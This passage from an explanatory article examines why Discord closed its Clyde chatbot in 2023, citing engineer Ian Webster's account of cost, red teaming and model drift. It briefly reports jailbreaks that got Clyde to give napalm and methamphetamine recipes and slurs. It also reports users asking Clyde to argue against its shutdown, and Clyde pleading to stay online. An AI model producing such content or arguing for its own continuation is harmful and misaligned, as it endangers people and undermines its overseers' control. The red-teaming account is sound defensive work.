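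Slone's statement describes Clyde as an experiment but doesn't explain why Discord shut it down. Discord had also called Clyde an experiment in March, when it planned to make the chatbot a fundamental part of the platform, and Slone did not say what had changed by November.

Some coverage of the closure also got Clyde's history wrong. HyScaler's *Discord AI Chatbot Clyde to Be Discontinued Soon* (2023) dated the launch to May 2021 and put "after 2 years" in its headline, but Discord announced the chatbot in March 2023 and it lasted less than nine months. HyScaler may have confused it with Discord's older helper of the same name, although it described a program that answered users' questions, which the older Clyde could not do. Horetski called Clyde one of Discord's most popular bots but gave no figures, and the same article noted that its availability was limited.

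### What Clyde's lead engineer said later

Ian Webster, who led the Clyde project at Discord, spoke about it publicly twice in 2024. He gave a conference talk, *Iterating on LLM apps at scale* (2024), and Anjney Midha interviewed him on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (2024). Midha had left Discord and become a partner at a16z.

Webster did not explain the closure on either occasion, but he described problems relevant to most of the proposed explanations. By the time of the podcast he ran Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI applications, so he had a commercial reason to stress how hard they are to make safe.

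In the talk, Webster said that Clyde "launched to over two hundred million users", which seems to contradict Slone's "small percentage of servers". He was probably giving Discord's total number of users. In the podcast he spoke of expanding Clyde to "millions of users", and a small percentage of Discord's servers could have that many.

### Jailbreaks and offensive replies

Redacto suggested in *Will Discord's Conversation Summaries Get Binned Like Clyde?* that Clyde's misbehavior "might have something to do with" its rapid end. The post lists slurs, hate speech, sexual messages and help for scammers, as well as the napalm and methamphetamine recipes. Redacto took much of this from a YouTube channel called No Text To Speech and offered no evidence about how Discord made its decision. The post also advertises a tool for deleting old messages.

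The evidence that Clyde gave offensive replies is somewhat stronger. Engadget's *Discord is already killing Clyde, its experimental OpenAI chatbot* (2023) mentioned screenshots, occasionally posted to Discord's subreddit, that showed how easily people could get "vile language" out of Clyde, but it did not blame the shutdown on such replies.

Discord's staff did worry about such replies. Webster said that security, legal and safety objections were the most frequent obstacles to launching anything. In the a16z podcast, Midha recalled that the legal team sent an anxious message the night before Clyde's release, with a screenshot of a rude reply from the chatbot, and that Discord postponed the release by a couple of days. Webster said that the grandma exploit came before Discord had begun testing Clyde systematically, and that it was "the catalyst for a lot of those changes". His team then attacked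 its own chatbot with hostile requests, a practice called red teaming. It also set a maximum acceptable rate of inappropriate replies and measured Clyde against it.

The napalm case was probably not the direct cause of the shutdown, since the OECD monitor dates it to 19 April 2023, almost seven months before the support note. In that time Discord extended Clyde to private messages, which it would probably not have done if it had judged the chatbot too dangerous to keep. Webster also said in the podcast that Discord solved many of its safety problems by moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that it accepted "a bit of risk" for a better product.

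An indirect effect is more plausible. Webster pointed out that at Discord's scale, a one-in-a-million failure would happen hundreds of times. A failure rate that was tolerable in a small test could therefore have deterred Discord from offering Clyde to everyone, and Discord would then have had less reason to continue the test.

The talk also helps explain why the system prompts that users posted contain no list of forbidden subjects. Webster said his team was tempted to add an instruction for every failure its tests found. The additions helped less and less, then began to make Clyde worse, and the team got better results by removing many of them.

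### Running costs and unreliable answers

The idea that Clyde was too expensive also comes from Webster, although he did not give cost as the reason for the shutdown. He said, without giving figures, that the trade-off between a model's cost and its accuracy became "a difficult problem" as Clyde expanded, because "this cost a lot".

Clyde was free to use, but every reply required a model to process text. Longer conversations use more computing because the software has to resend the earlier messages with each request. More users and longer chats would both have raised Discord's costs without bringing in direct income.

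A better model would have raised them further. Webster said that in long conversations the weaker models, including GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama, drifted from the system prompt, and Clyde began to sound like generic ChatGPT, which users disliked. Discord tried having GPT-4 write occasional, randomly chosen replies to bring the conversation back to the prompt. Webster thought this worked reasonably well but doubted it was a good general method.

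These remarks confirm users' guess that Clyde ran on GPT-3.5 and show that it also used other models. They also suggest that Discord was limiting its use of GPT-4, since it would probably have used the model for every reply if it could afford to. This is hard to reconcile with Webster's statement in the podcast that Discord upgraded to GPT-4, unless the upgrade came later or covered only part of the system.

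Cost is the most concrete of the possible reasons because Webster, who led the project, described it as a problem his team had to manage, and because it would have grown with every step toward a full release. But he did not say that it led to the shutdown.

Clyde's unreliability, the subject of complaints such as those from TimeShade and Eaglewing747, is another possible reason. Someone replied to Eaglewing747 that Clyde "doesn't remember users or messages", treating this as a limit of the product. Neither complaint shows what Discord thought. Poor answers alone are also a weak explanation, since GPT-4 was already available and Webster considered it a large improvement. The explanation is stronger when combined with cost, because Discord would have had to pay for the better answers.

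### Privacy complaints

Some users wanted Clyde removed because of privacy concerns. *Regarding the current reveal of Discord pushing their AI Bot onto servers* demanded a setting to stop Clyde from reading the writer's data and a way to delete any data it had already collected. The post also blamed Clyde's rollout for making Discord crash, but didn't describe any connection between the two.

Privacy is an unlikely reason for the closure. Discord removed Clyde, which people had to summon, but kept Conversation Summaries, an AI feature that processes whole channels. The dispute over the privacy policy had also ended in March, when Discord restored its promises about calls.

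Privacy did make Clyde harder to improve, however. Webster said that privacy and other constraints prevented his team from turning users' live conversations into tests. The team instead collected examples from employees who used Clyde and from public posts on Twitter and Reddit. His account is some evidence against the fear that Discord was freely reusing what people wrote to the chatbot, although he is a former insider describing his own project.

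### A paid return, or no need for a chatbot

Warren speculated that Discord might bring Clyde back for subscribers to Nitro, its paid membership, or might have learned from the test that it did not need a built-in chatbot. Gizmodo also raised the possibility of a revamped and perhaps paid comeback. IT World Canada repeated both of Warren's guesses as speculation and added no evidence.

Discord does not seem to have released the paid version. Releasebot's *Discord Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Discord's review of Nitro's year, published on 5 November 2026. The review lists larger file uploads, early access to Clips, profile decorations and a library of more than 50 games, but no chatbot. It covers only 2026, so Discord could have considered a paid Clyde earlier and dropped the idea.

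The guess that Discord did not need Clyde is more plausible, though not for the reason given in eTeknix's *Discord Shuts Down It's AI Chatbot* (2023). The writer used Discord almost daily but had never heard of Clyde, and took this as a sign of low interest. But Discord had offered Clyde to only a small share of servers, so most users had no chance to try it. Engadget reported that some people complained that their servers never received it, which suggests at least some unmet demand.

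Webster, the project's leader, gave a more informative account of users on the a16z podcast. He said people came to Discord to have fun and socialize, and did not think of it as a place for homework or other common ChatGPT tasks. His team therefore moved away from a helpful assistant and tried to make Clyde feel like an ordinary member of the chat. That left Discord with a general-purpose chatbot meant mainly to be entertaining company, on a platform where users already had other people to talk to.

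Discord also didn't need to run its own chatbot to have chatbots on its platform. Many of its users already had AI apps made by others, and Warren noted that the company was offering outside developers money and other resources to build more. If Clyde was expensive and duplicated what those developers supplied, Discord had a good business reason to shut it down. This explanation fits Slone's description of Clyde as an experiment and Discord's later behavior, but the company published no figures on how many people used Clyde or how often they returned.

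### How users took the news

Reactions to the announcement ranged from surprise that Clyde existed to disappointment that it was shutting down. Horetski quoted one person who had not known about the chatbot despite using Discord more than any other platform, and another who wrote "NOOOOOOO it was so much fun."

*Clyde is our friend*, a post on Discord's forum, described the chatbot as the liveliest member of the poster's community, one that joined in casually and comforted people when they felt low. The group promised not to forget Clyde and planned to spend the remaining time with it. The post also complained that Discord had given no information about Clyde's future and no clear way to send feedback, although the support note thanked users for theirs. Posts like this show that Discord's attempt to make Clyde feel like a regular user worked for some people, but not how many.

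Another post, *Clyde Is Leaving?!?* (2023), mourned the chatbot in mock-solemn language and called its removal "murder". The author and some friends had asked Clyde about the shutdown. It said it thought Discord was closing it "to focus on other features" and that it would miss them all. When they asked it to argue for its survival, it listed joy, entertainment and a sense of community. One commenter hoped Discord would reverse the decision. Another wrote that Clyde had "already caused enough damage to the platform", without saying what the damage was.

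Clyde's explanation is not evidence of Discord's motives. Companies often say they are closing a product to concentrate on other features, so a language model would be likely to generate that reason whether or not it was true. Clyde had no access to the staff discussions behind the decision, and nothing suggests that anyone put the real reason into the system prompt or other text supplied to the model. If its software had found the support note through a web search, the answer might have echoed Discord's promise of "new features and experiences".

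The author suspected that Discord was forcing Clyde to be vague, but a model without information would also give a vague answer. The casual personality that Webster said his team wanted could also explain Clyde's apparent sadness. He said the team tested for that personality by checking whether replies began with a lowercase letter, as Clyde's plea to stay online does ("i'd say i bring joy").

### The other AI features and Discord's later products

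Conversation Summaries outlasted Clyde. Discord's help page for the feature, still online in June 2026, describes a bar at the top of a channel that shows the current topic and opens a list of recent discussions, with a short extract and some of the participants for each. Members can hide the bar for themselves, and administrators can switch it off for a channel or a whole server. According to the page, the feature is still limited to "select servers", more than three years after its announcement. Discord predicts there that it will become "a core part of the server experience", much the same prediction it once made about Clyde.

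The summaries have also drawn a privacy complaint. According to Redacto, the YouTube channel No Text To Speech examined the data Discord sent to users' devices and found that summaries still showed who had discussed a topic after those people deleted their messages. Redacto concluded that this broke Discord's own terms and advised administrators to turn the feature off. The finding is specific enough for others to check, but Redacto reports it secondhand and sells a deletion tool.

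Discord has since used summaries more publicly, on the new web pages for its listed servers. *Discord To Put Public Chats On Pages Search Engines Can Show* (Southern, 2026) describes these as AI summaries. It is unclear whether they use the same system as the 2023 feature.

It is less clear what happened to AutoMod AI, which was supposed to interpret a server's written rules. Discord's current help page introduces the older AutoMod, which has keyword filters, and not the AI version. Discord does not appear to have announced the end of AutoMod AI, so it may have dropped the feature or absorbed parts of it into its other moderation systems.

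Discord also does not appear to have launched another general chatbot of its own. Its product announcements from October and early November 2026, as collected by Releasebot, are about gift cards, file sharing, Nitro benefits and fixes to the app.
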